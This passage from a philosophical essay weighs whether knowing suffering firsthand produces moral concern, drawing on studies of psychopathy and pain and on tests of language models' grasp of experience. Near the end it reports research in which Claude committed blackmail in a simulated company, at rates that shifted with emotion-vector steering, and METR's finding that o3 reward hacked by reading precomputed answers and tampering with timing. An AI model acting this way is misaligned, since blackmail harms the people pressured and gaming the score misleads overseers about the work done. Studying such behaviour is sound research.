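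The wording of the dilemmas is also a problem, because Cima and colleagues asked "Would you?", which is a question about a person's own conduct. If the offenders knew right from wrong and didn't care, their answers should have shown that they didn't care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that psychopathic traits affect what people would choose but not what they judge acceptable, which is the pattern we would expect from the slogan. Perhaps the Dutch offenders said what they thought they ought to do, or what they thought would look best.

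*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of 27 samples with 4,376 participants in total. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in moral judgement scores.

| | Correlation with psychopathy |
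|---|---|
| Unusual moral judgement, all tests | 0.14 |
| Dilemmas | 0.16 |
| Tests of moral reasoning | 0.10 |
| Published samples | 0.18 |
| Unpublished samples | 0.03 |
| Importance given to preventing harm | −0.26 |
| Importance given to loyalty | −0.07 |

The figures for moral reasoning, unpublished samples and loyalty were not significantly different from zero. The results also varied a lot between samples, and judging by the few unpublished ones, even 0.14 may be too high. On the dilemmas, "unusual" meant being more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Many moral philosophers think that is the right answer, so it is poor evidence of moral ignorance.

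The last two rows come from a separate analysis of studies that asked people which considerations matter to their moral judgements. Psychopathic people gave less weight to harm, as one would expect if they understood it but didn't care. But Marshall and colleagues warn that the correlation for harm was not clearly larger than the correlations for most other concerns, and that a difference in priorities does not necessarily show a failure to understand.

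Trolley problems may be a poor test for such a failure. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for the victim. In its experiments, psychopathic traits affected judgements about frightening people much more than judgements about injuring them. If psychopathic people feel little fear, as many psychologists think, this looks like the specific kind of mistake that the acquaintance account predicts. It could also be a difference in values, because someone can know exactly how frightening a threat is and see nothing wrong with making it.

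Researchers can separate these explanations by asking some people whether they personally find an action acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people only misunderstand society's standards, psychopathy should affect both sets of answers equally. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes such an experiment with American online workers and concludes that misunderstanding and different personal standards both play a part.

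Philosophers have often been more certain than the evidence allows. Marshall and colleagues quote Levy's 2008 claim that psychopaths lack the moral knowledge needed for moral responsibility. By 2014 Levy described the account built on Blair's test as "popular, but highly controversial". In *Philosophers On Psychopaths* (2017), Jalava and Griffiths argue that many philosophers excuse psychopaths because of serious impairments that a careful reading of the studies does not support. The same caution applies to anyone who wants to treat psychopaths as real-life paperclip maximisers, because weak evidence that they lack moral knowledge is not strong evidence that they have all of it.

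### Empathy on request

Moral tests mostly measure what people think about suffering. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) tested whether psychopathic offenders respond to other people's suffering as if it were their own. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched short films of two hands. One hand touched the other in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way (Meffert in Medical Xpress, 2013).

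The men first watched the films as they would watch any film they liked. Then they watched again while trying to feel what the people in the films felt. Finally, the researchers touched or slapped the men's own hands, much as in the films, to find which parts of the brain responded. During the first viewing, those areas responded less strongly in the psychopathic offenders than in the other men. When the researchers asked everyone to empathise, the difference became much smaller.

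Psychopathic offenders may be able to empathise but seldom do so without a prompt. This would explain how a man sensitive enough to charm a stranger can also be callous enough to rob her. The University of Groningen (2013), where Meffert did the research, suggested that therapists might teach such patients to use the empathy they have instead of trying to create it, though it added that this needed further study.

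*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the only evidence is brain activity. As with Danziger's patients, the activity may show only that a slap seemed important, and a researcher's instruction could make it seem so. *Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity of Vicarious Neural Pain Responses in Psychopathy* used a more specific measure. Its 21 participants, who were not prisoners, felt painful pressure and watched live video of a stranger feeling the same thing. In people with more psychopathic traits, the pattern of activity in the left anterior insula while they watched was less like the pattern during their own pain. The researchers no longer saw this relation after they prompted participants to empathise. That agrees with Meffert's result, but a study of 21 people can easily miss a real relation.

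Pearce also needs evidence that empathy changes what people do, and *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits* (Mayer, 2018) provides some. Violent offenders and a comparison group watched videos, some of them designed to produce empathy, and then decided how much money to share with another person. The offenders shared less overall, but both groups shared substantially more after the empathy videos. This gives Pearce some support, although participants may have guessed that the videos were meant to make them share more. Sharing more is also a much weaker effect than being unable to harm anyone, which is what Pearce expected of an agent with full insight.

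### Two readings of psychopathy

When Shminux raised psychopaths as a counterexample in 2013, Pearce replied that they have "a profound cognitive deficit". He meant that they fail to see through the egocentric bias, as he thought most people partly do. He suspected that all humans would count as partly psychopathic by the standards of a wiser being. Shminux thought that psychopaths might see through the bias and still put themselves first, and might even regard their lack of empathy as an advantage.

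A brain-imaging study summarised in Aftermath's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025) seems to fit Pearce's description. Participants imagined painful accidents happening to themselves and then to someone else. Areas linked to feeling physical pain responded normally in everyone. In areas linked to empathy, participants with high psychopathy scores responded most strongly when they imagined themselves in pain, and less strongly than other people when they imagined someone else in pain.

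But this is also how someone would respond if he knew that other people's pain was just as bad for them and cared only about his own. If a psychopath is under an illusion, he should be wrong about something. Suppose a mugger believes that a broken wrist will hurt his victim as much as it would hurt him and that she will have trouble sleeping for months, and both beliefs are true. Pearce could say that the mugger still fails to represent her perspective as vividly as his own. That may well be true, but it doesn't make any of his beliefs about her false.

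Mistakes about feelings would support Pearce's view more, but the evidence that psychopaths make them is mixed. According to Cima and colleagues, some studies found that psychopaths recognise emotions such as fear and sadness normally, while others found differences. Even if psychopaths do make more mistakes, those mistakes would have to explain the harm they do. A man who misses a woman's frightened look may harm her out of ignorance, but this doesn't explain why he continues when she tells him that she is terrified.

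Meffert's result complicates both readings. If psychopathic offenders can, when they try, feel something of what another person feels, Shminux can't treat them as people who fully share suffering and remain indifferent, because in ordinary life they rarely share it. Pearce has to explain why they don't try more often. They may not care enough about other people to make the effort. Their lack of concern would then explain their lack of acquaintance, but Pearce's argument requires the reverse.

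A better experiment would ask psychopathic offenders to empathise with someone in pain, check that they were doing so, and then let them pay to stop the pain. If they paid as readily as other people, that would support Pearce's view that sharing suffering motivates. If they fully shared the suffering but kept the money, the third of the four positions, that acquaintance is necessary for understanding but does not motivate, would look more plausible. Researchers would still need to measure how fully the offenders shared the suffering without relying on whether they helped.

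### Pain without distress

Unlike psychopathic offenders, some patients seem not to mind their own pain, which bears on Bensinger's question of whether a feeling can be separated from its motivational role.

In 1948 two American doctors, C. D. Hawkes and Nicholas Gotten, reported on ten dying patients. Surgeons had given them prefrontal lobotomies, which cut connections in the front of the brain, because nothing else could relieve their pain. All ten said they realised some pain was present when they thought about it, "but expressed indifference to it" (quoted in Goldstick, 2023, *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself*).

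Some people who have not had a lobotomy also report pain that does not bother them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* mentions patients on morphine, cancer patients after a smaller operation on the cingulate cortex, and people with pain asymbolia, an extremely rare condition that can follow damage to the insula. Someone with asymbolia can say that a pinprick is painful and whether it is sharp or dull, but may not pull her hand away, and may even smile.

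If these patients are right about what they feel, pain does not necessarily motivate even the person who feels it. That challenges the starting point of Pearce's argument, that agony is intrinsically disturbing to whoever has it. The patients noticed their pain when they thought about it, which seems to meet Atiq's requirement that a person attend to a pain to know it, but they still didn't mind it.

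The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw that such reports create a conflict between two common beliefs, that we mind pain and that we know when we are in pain. If a patient sincerely says she is in pain but doesn't mind it, either people can have pains they don't mind or she is mistaken about being in pain.

Goldstick favours saying that she isn't really in pain. He defines pain as a bodily sensation that a person immediately wants to be rid of, so a sensation without that aversion is not what we call pain. He draws on a dispute about soldiers wounded at the Battle of Anzio in the Second World War. Many of them denied that their extensive wounds hurt, or wanted no pain relief, though they complained as loudly as anyone about a clumsy injection. Some scientists concluded that joy at leaving the battlefield alive had blocked the men's reaction to their pain but not the pain itself. The psychologist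 Ronald Melzack and the neurologist K. L. Casey thought this meant believing in pain that isn't painful, and found it more sensible to say the men felt no pain from their wounds.

Many of the soldiers said so themselves. The lobotomy patients, however, said that their pain was still there, so on Goldstick's definition they were wrong to call it pain. He thinks it is sometimes reasonable to correct people in this way, because ordinary ways of speaking can be confused. But he argues only that a language could have a rule against calling a sensation "pain" when the person has no aversion to it, and he allows that such a sensation might otherwise feel just like pain.

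The best reply on Pearce's behalf is that the patients no longer have the whole state, because they have kept the sensation but lost the distress. Only a patient who found her pain unbearable but had no inclination to make it stop would refute the claim that distress motivates, and none of these reports describes such a patient.

If we accept this reply and make wanting to be rid of a sensation part of what "pain" means, then it is true by definition that people in pain want relief, and the patients are not counterexamples. But an agent could then know exactly how the sensation feels without knowing pain, and we would need a separate argument that it must ever feel the aversion too.

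The philosopher Colin Klein thinks instead that people with asymbolia feel ordinary pain but have lost a general concern for their own bodies, so a warning about the body no longer matters to them. He points out that they often ignore threats that cause no pain, such as a raised fist. If he is right, pain motivates only those who already care about their bodies. A paperclip maximiser that saw its own body only as material for paperclips could feel a great deal of pain without being motivated by it.

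All this evidence comes from a few patients with damaged or drugged brains. The ten lobotomy patients were dying, and the operation often left people indifferent to many things besides pain. Patients who reported "some pain" may also have felt much less than before. The reports show that people can speak of pain without minding it, which is reason to doubt that pain and minding it are inseparable. But they can't show that the pain felt the same as before the operation.

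### Having been through it

If acquaintance with suffering produces concern, people who have suffered through a hardship should be kindest to others facing the same one. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren tested this in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (2015).

In one experiment, people who had signed up to jump into the icy water of Lake Michigan read about a man called Pat, who planned to jump but lost his nerve at the last minute. Those who read the story after jumping felt less compassion and more contempt for Pat than those who read it before. In another experiment, participants read about an unemployed man who failed to find work and began selling drugs. Those who had got through unemployment themselves were less compassionate toward him than those who were still unemployed or those who had never lost a job.

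People who had been bullied were more compassionate than others towards a teenager described as coping well with bullies. They were less compassionate only when the teenager failed to cope and lashed out. The researchers propose that people find it hard to remember how bad a past hardship felt but easily remember that they got through it, so they conclude that it can't be so difficult and blame those who don't manage.

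A defender of the acquaintance account can reply that these people no longer know what the hardship is like, and that they remember the water was cold much as Mary, in her room, knew that tomatoes are red. *Empathy Gaps for Social Pain* (Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald, 2011) supports part of this reply. Participants played a computer game of catch, and the other players stopped throwing the ball to some of them. Those who had just felt this small rejection gave higher estimates of how much rejection hurts other people than those who were included. Nearly everyone has felt left out at some time, so the difference must come from feeling it now.

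The two sets of findings are compatible because the researchers asked in 2011 how much something hurts, and in 2015 mainly how much compassion people felt for someone who had failed to endure it. A person can remember accurately that unemployment is miserable and still think that someone who didn't endure it should have. A higher estimate of pain also isn't necessarily more accurate, since someone who is hurting from a rejection may exaggerate how much rejection hurts everyone else.

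Pearce could reconcile the 2011 result with his view, at least in part, since a memory of suffering is seldom as vivid as the suffering was. The later experiments are harder to reconcile with the view that having suffered is enough for concern. They also show concern in people without that experience, since those who had never lost a job were kinder to the man who had lost his than those who had. Most people expect the opposite. When Ruttan and her colleagues asked 112 people which of two teachers would be more compassionate towards the teenager who lashed out, 99 chose the one who had been bullied at school.

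## Tests of what language models learn about experience and value from text

Everyone in these studies had felt pain, fear or disappointment, but nobody has shown that a language model has ever felt anything. Its developers train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text, and adjust it slightly whenever it predicts badly. Much of that text describes bereavements, hangovers and divorces, so the model is trained on far more descriptions of grief than any one bereaved person could give.

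A language model that learns about experience from text is in much the same position as the doctor who has never felt pain. If descriptions are enough for accurate prediction, a good model should judge human experiences about as well as people do, and better descriptions should correct its mistakes. The acquaintance account is compatible with any test score, but many of its defenders also expect models to make persistent errors where firsthand experience matters most.

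### Whether thought needs senses

Some philosophers and computer scientists think a system without senses can't think, however well it scores on tests. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out their argument in two premises, that language models lack senses and that genuine thought requires them.

Chalmers rejects the second premise. He imagines a "pure thinker", a conscious being that has never been able to see, hear, touch or even picture anything. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something similar, a man created floating in the air with his limbs apart, who would still know that he existed. A pure thinker could presumably judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers argues that because we can coherently imagine such a being, it is possible unless we have some reason to think otherwise, such as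 a discovery that all thinking has a hidden sensory ingredient. He finds no good evidence for one. Sensory experience may well be part of the human concept of red, but it is much less plausibly part of the concept of two.

Someone who still expects that discovery can object that the pure thinker isn't really thinking. Chalmers calls what it does instead "schminking" and replies that schminking would be as good as thinking in many ways. It would certainly be good enough to predict whether a widow will sell her factory.

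Chalmers's pure thinker could understand logic, causation and the mathematical structure of a scientific theory, but it could have concepts such as red, loud and painful only in the way Mary has the concept of red in her room. Language would help it a lot. After enough sentences about Barack Obama, it could think about him, as most people who have never met him do, but it still wouldn't fully grasp "painful". Chalmers argues that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought in language models, and that a model which could think but not sense would have the same limits. He doesn't claim that language models do think.

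If Chalmers is right, a model might learn how experiences relate to each other without learning what they are like. Researchers can test whether it learns the relations.

### Colours, sounds and tastes

If we place colours that people rate as similar close together, they form a wheel that runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Musical notes arranged the same way form a spiral, because a note sounds similar both to its neighbours and to the same note an octave higher.

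An early test, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh et al., 2023), asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of pitches, loudnesses, colours, consonants, tastes and timbres. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six modalities and reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral. The paper describes these results as a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains, since a better model might extract more.

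The predictive account and Chalmers's argument both led us to expect this result. It is slightly less impressive for colours, because the researchers identified them by hex codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light as numbers. A model could achieve part of the result by arithmetic.

The wheel also leaves open how any colour looks. Imagine rotating it by half a turn, so that each colour takes the place of the one opposite. All the distances stay the same, so a person who had always seen colours this way round would give the same similarity ratings as everyone else. (Real colour space is a little lopsided, so the swap might not be perfect.)

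Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, suggests comparing models trained only on text with models that have some connection to the world. If researchers find no measurable difference between their concepts, she argues, there is little basis for claiming that the connection matters to the questions at hand. Defenders of the acquaintance account would answer that the measurements cover only structure, but they would still have to explain why a missing experience made no difference to anything researchers measured.

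### Ratings of words

In practice, researchers do find differences. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The models received the same instructions as the human volunteers and rated, for example, how exciting the word "flower" is, how much people experience a flower by smell, and how much they use their torso to experience it.

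The researchers then asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of picturing and similar | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movements | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The theory that concepts depend on bodily experience predicts the decline from the first row to the last. It has more trouble explaining the first row, which includes emotional ratings, because a model that has never been excited should presumably find excitement difficult too. On the predictive account, both results occur because people often write about their feelings but seldom about the movements of their torso, so the text contains more information about feelings.

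GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images, were closer to people on visual ratings, on how easy a thing is to picture, and on how it feels to touch. That fits the view that sensory input helps. But an image file is a list of numbers, and it can supply information about flowers whether or not the model sees anything as Mary finally does. The two models were also newer than the other two, so images may not explain the whole improvement. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also reports that larger models rate words more as people do.

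The remaining errors would count against the predictive account if no description could correct them. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to correct them without giving a model any senses. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how strongly they experience things through each sense and each part of the body. They then measured how far apart each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in people's ratings, and correlated the two sets of distances. On 1,572 English words, the correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

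The model had learned more than a list of answers, since a version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on the English words. That version was trained only on ratings for the senses, yet its correlation with people's ratings for movements rose from 0.105 to 0.345. A version trained on questions and answers improved much less, so part of what the model learned may have been how to do a rating task. Although GPT-4o-mini can process images, before the extra training its ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

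This is good evidence for the predictive account. A sentence such as "hippos are bald" could correct a mistake about appearance in someone born blind, and here a few thousand ratings corrected many mistakes about the senses at once, though the ratings came from people who have those senses.

### What models mention without being asked

A model can answer correctly when asked about something and still not mention it unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and mere verbal association. They then compared the mix of answers for each noun with the mix people had given.

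The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models were no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

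The results changed when the researchers asked the same models directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including how closely each word is related to emotion, morality or touch. The best model now reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The researchers also found internal features in one family of models that were connected with the senses and social life. When they strengthened these features, the model mentioned more properties of the matching kind.

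The acquaintance account predicted the first result, and the predictive account predicted the second. The models resemble Bourget's smoker, or the psychopathic offenders who seemed to empathise mainly on request. Another possible explanation is that companies train chat models to give tidy, informative answers, so a model asked for the properties of "justice" may answer as if asked for something like a dictionary entry. The 0.97 is also a demanding standard because it compares groups, and one person's list would match the average less closely.

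Older chatbots had a similar weakness with values. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about human dignity. All three answered well when the question mentioned dignity, as in a story about a policeman who orders an Indian man off a pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. The researchers also gave them four scenarios that involved a value the question did not mention. Of the twelve results, one was a success, two were mixed and nine were failures.

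The chatbots could state a value but missed cases where it applied, like the caterer who can state the vegetarians' objection and still serves them gelatine. Khamassi and colleagues concluded that reliable alignment with human values requires understanding those values, people's intentions and the effects of actions. Seven prompts are too few to show much about what the chatbots lacked, and models have improved a great deal since then.

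### Emotional and moral judgement

In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The tests describe a situation and ask, for example, what the person in it probably feels or what would help. The models got 81% of the answers right on average, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. One of the models, GPT-4, also wrote new questions, which a total of 467 people found about as hard as the originals.

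The predictive account predicts this result. The human volunteers had all felt anger and embarrassment, yet they scored no higher than 56%. However, theory or expert opinion usually determines the correct answers to such tests. A high score therefore shows that a model knows what people generally accept about emotions, but the model may still be wrong about what a particular angry person feels.

Researchers can check whether a model predicts people's moral choices, even though those choices have no agreed answers. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder asked models to imitate or advise people in 22 realistic dilemmas and compared the results with the choices of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would do more good, the models had a stronger preference than people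 for doing nothing. Most models were also biased towards answering "no", so they reversed their advice when the researchers reworded the question.

These errors are large. The researchers compared models with and without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. A lack of moral feeling can't explain the difference between the two kinds of model, because neither is known to have any.

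Also in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model directly on people's choices. Their data contained over ten million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological theories did. Most of the experiments concerned gambles, learning and memory, so this success may not extend to moral choices.

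There are also many situations that no experiment has covered. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he has never had a chance to show that he minds scorpions in his bedroom, yet anybody could guess it. He thinks such guesses work because people value most things for the sake of something else. The value of an outcome is then its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

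value of o = r(o) + sum over other outcomes x of (expected value from x if o happens − expected value from x if o doesn't happen)

Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and a vaccination cuts her chance of getting it from 20% to 5%. The expected value from flu is −5 with the vaccination and −20 without it, so the vaccination gains her 15. If the sore arm it causes is worth −2 to her, the vaccination is worth 13 overall. A model can predict from her feelings about flu that she will want the vaccination, even if she has never mentioned vaccination.

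This explains how an agent could predict values it does not hold, including values about events that have never happened. But the calculation needs some values to start from. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's remark that a man can say he exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can't give any reason why he hates pain. Mørch thinks that someone who has felt pain knows the reason. A model can learn from reports that people hate pain, and by how much, and its other predictions will be the same as if it knew the reason. On Mørch's view, it would still lack an explanation of why people hate pain.

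### Three kinds of understanding inside a model

A correct answer might come from an enormous table of memorised sentences, so some researchers look inside the models rather than only at their answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats understanding as seeing connections and distinguishes three tiers of it.

The first tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a "feature", a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something in the input, for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for the bridge's name, indirect descriptions of it in several languages, and pictures of it, and was most active only when the input was about that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to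 ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature influenced the model's answers rather than merely accompanying them.

The second is state-of-the-world understanding, which connects concepts into facts. When a model reads a name such as "Michael Jordan", some of its layers combine the two words into a feature for the person, and others add associated information stored in its parameters, such as a link to basketball. The model can then use that link to answer questions phrased in ways it has not encountered before.

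The third is principled understanding, which means finding a rule that ties many facts together. The evidence for it is grokking, in which a model trained on a task such as clock arithmetic may do little more than memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly begin to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list with a short method. Wilkenfeld, who defines understanding as compression, would say that the model's understanding had improved.

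Beckmann and Queloz add that the more sophisticated mechanisms don't replace the cruder ones, so the same model may answer one question by applying a rule and the next by recalling a phrase. Grokking is also easiest to study in small models that do arithmetic. Finding that one of these models has learned a short method for clock arithmetic doesn't show that any model has a short theory of grief.

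None of the three tiers refers to experience. Someone who accepts this framework has already accepted something close to the predictive account, so the findings can't settle the dispute with the acquaintance account. They are better evidence against the view that models only match strings of words.

### Emotion concepts inside models

Researchers have used the same methods to look for emotions. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced the model components that produce expressions of six basic emotions in English text. Adjusting those components controlled the emotional tone of a model's writing more accurately than asking the model for that tone.

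In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported patterns for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, rebuilt the method to test two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had the models write nine short stories for each emotion without naming it, fed the stories back in, and averaged the internal activity. That average, u, still reflects features that any story would have. So they also used 40 neutral texts, found the main directions p₁, p₂ and so on in which the activity for those texts varied, and subtracted them:

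emotion vector = u − [(u · p₁)p₁ + (u · p₂)p₂ + …]

They then looked for the direction along which the 171 emotion vectors differed most. In both models, this direction roughly matched people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with correlations as high as 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The match for arousal, which runs from calm to excited, was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's stories and about 0.2 with Apertus's.

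So the models had arranged emotions somewhat as people do, without being instructed to. Supporters of the predictive account should expect this, because a model can better predict what a frightened character says next if it tracks fear. Sceptics may wonder whether the signal reflects only the topic. A word such as "rejected" could produce the same signal in a model that had learned nothing about how rejection matters to people. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) tested this by keeping the topic the same and changing whether the event was good or bad. The signal reversed more often than chance would explain.

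### How the emotion vectors affect behaviour

A pattern in a model's internal activity can match an emotion without affecting what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a vector to that activity while the model runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers placed Claude in a simulated company where it had an opportunity to commit blackmail, and it did so 22% of the time. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector and weakened the "calm" one, the rate rose to 72%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%.

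Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found similar directions in three other models. People's pleasantness ratings for 44,728 individual words correlated at 0.71 with the words' positions on a model's own pleasantness direction. Steering along that direction moved the tone of the text by about three quarters of a point either way on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that such steering also changes behaviour because many behaviours begin with characteristic words, such as "sorry" or "sure", which have an emotional tone of their own. Steering towards a tone makes some of these words more likely, and the behaviour follows. This may partly explain Claude's blackmail too, although planning blackmail takes more than an opening word.

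Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied how the language model Gemma-2-9B responds to descriptions of pain and pleasure. The model's goal was to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and it would score the number it chose. Sometimes the instructions added that choosing 3 would cause it a momentary pain, ranging from extremely mild to excruciating, or that choosing 2 would bring it pleasure. The model reliably chose 3 when the instructions mentioned no feelings, but almost never when they said that 3 would cause pain.

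Bianco and Shiller could tell pain from pleasure perfectly from the model's activity, even in its earliest layers. But word counts from the prompt could also largely tell them apart, so that result may reflect little more than the presence of the word "pain". Their steering experiment is more informative, because adding the difference between the pleasure and pain patterns at certain later points shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3.

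This result supports Pearce less than it first appears to. The model represented pain and chose to avoid it, but the pain was supposed to be its own, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model would give up a point to spare anyone else. The model may also be following a pattern in human writing, in which people who expect pain usually avoid it. Bianco and Shiller take no position on whether the model feels anything.

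### What a working representation leaves open

The Anthropic researchers describe Claude as having "functional emotions" and leave open whether it feels them. Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists who study emotion, think even the functional description goes too far, though they don't insist on a body or on conscious feeling. In their view, the functions of emotion are to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the whole system responds to it. A frightened person's attention narrows, for example, her decisions speed up, and the change lasts until the danger has passed.

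They give Claude partial credit for interpretation, since its vectors track what is emotionally significant in a conversation. But they doubt that a single consistent vector for fear is much like human fear, which doesn't produce the same pattern of brain activity every time. They think the vector looks more like the learned meaning of the word "fear". They also see no sign of reorganisation, because the model performs the same fixed sequence of computations whichever vector is active.

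The point about consistency may depend partly on the instruments. Brain scans blur together the activity of many cells, whereas researchers can read a model's activity exactly, so they may find regularities in a model that a scanner would miss in a person. The point about reorganisation is stronger, but it needs testing. A model's computations run in a fixed order, but the earlier words it draws on change with the context. Researchers could measure whether a fear vector narrows that selection and for how long. Goldenberg and Gross say they would be willing to say that a model has emotions if there were evidence of sustained changes across several processes.

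Even that evidence would not settle whether the model feels anything. Someone who thinks a feeling is just a state with the right causes and effects would count it as evidence that the model feels something, but someone who thinks phenomenal character is a further matter would say the model might still be in Mary's position. People can also use an emotion concept without feeling the emotion. A novelist writing about a drowning man has to keep his panic in mind, and it affects what she writes, but she may be calm herself.

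The steering results do matter for the idea of a sandboxed simulation. Yudkowsky's maximiser could model human desperation without letting it influence its plans. In Claude, a representation learned from descriptions of desperate people can change what the model does, although its developers didn't design it that way. A system trained on human writing may therefore be more like a person who imagines a friend's funeral and cries. This is little reason to expect such a system to care about others, since the desperation representation made Claude more willing to blackmail people.

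### Memorised answers and borrowed experience

One problem with most of these tests is that a model may have seen the answers in training. Xu used word ratings that psychologists had published before some of the models were trained, and standard emotion tests have circulated for years. A model that memorised the answers could seem able to judge new cases when it can't.

Memorization doesn't easily explain the pattern of results, however. The models did worse on the sensory ratings than on the emotional ones, although both were equally public. No model came close to matching the human answers that Chlapanis and colleagues used, which were also public. Memorization could more easily explain Schlegel's result. GPT-4 wrote new questions, which shows that it could do more than repeat old ones, but the researchers gave those questions to people, so the models' 81% score still comes from the published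 tests.

The second problem, that the people who wrote the training text had the experiences themselves, is harder to remove. Let X be what people experience, T the text they write about it, and M a model trained only on that text. Like a model computed from Flint's video recordings, M can't contain more information about X than its source does:

I(X;M) ≤ I(X;T)

A high score therefore shows that the text contains a lot of information and that the model can use it, but not that anyone could have worked out the same things without written accounts from people who had the experience.

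How much this matters depends on the claim. On the predictive account, it doesn't matter where an agent got its information, and a paperclip maximiser could read the same text. But if the claim is that physical facts alone would be enough, as in Mary's case, these tests provide hardly any evidence. Wu's correction of the sensory ratings shows this limitation most clearly, because people with working senses had to supply the corrections.

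A cleaner test would be to remove every first-person report of one experience, such as toothache, from the training text, and then check how well the model predicted what people with toothache say. If the model failed, the reports must have contained information that it couldn't get from dentistry textbooks. If it succeeded, critics could still argue that it had inferred its predictions from reports of earache.

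## AI systems that represent what people want and act against it

Many language models can now describe accurately what a user wants, however they learned to do so, but this doesn't guarantee that they will help the user get it. A taxi driver who can tell that his passenger is new to the city might point out the sights, or he might take a longer route to raise the fare.

When older AI systems did something their designers didn't want, ignorance was usually enough to explain it. For example, a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to collect points instead of racing, but it had no concept of a race. Ignorance is a much less convincing explanation when a system can describe what its designers wanted.

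### Gaming the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that several new models did this in tests of programming and AI research, and concentrates on OpenAI's o3. In one test, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. Its program looked up the answer the scoring system had already worked out and interfered with the timing, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

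METR then asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention. It asked ten times, and o3 answered "no" every time.

| Tests of o3 | Runs with reward hacking | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | 39 | 128 | 30.4% |
| One of those tasks (Optimize LLM Foundry) | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| A broader set of tasks (HCAST) | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

On the research tasks, o3 could see all of the scoring code. METR thinks this made the code easier to get around and may have prompted o3 to try. The true rates of reward hacking may be higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

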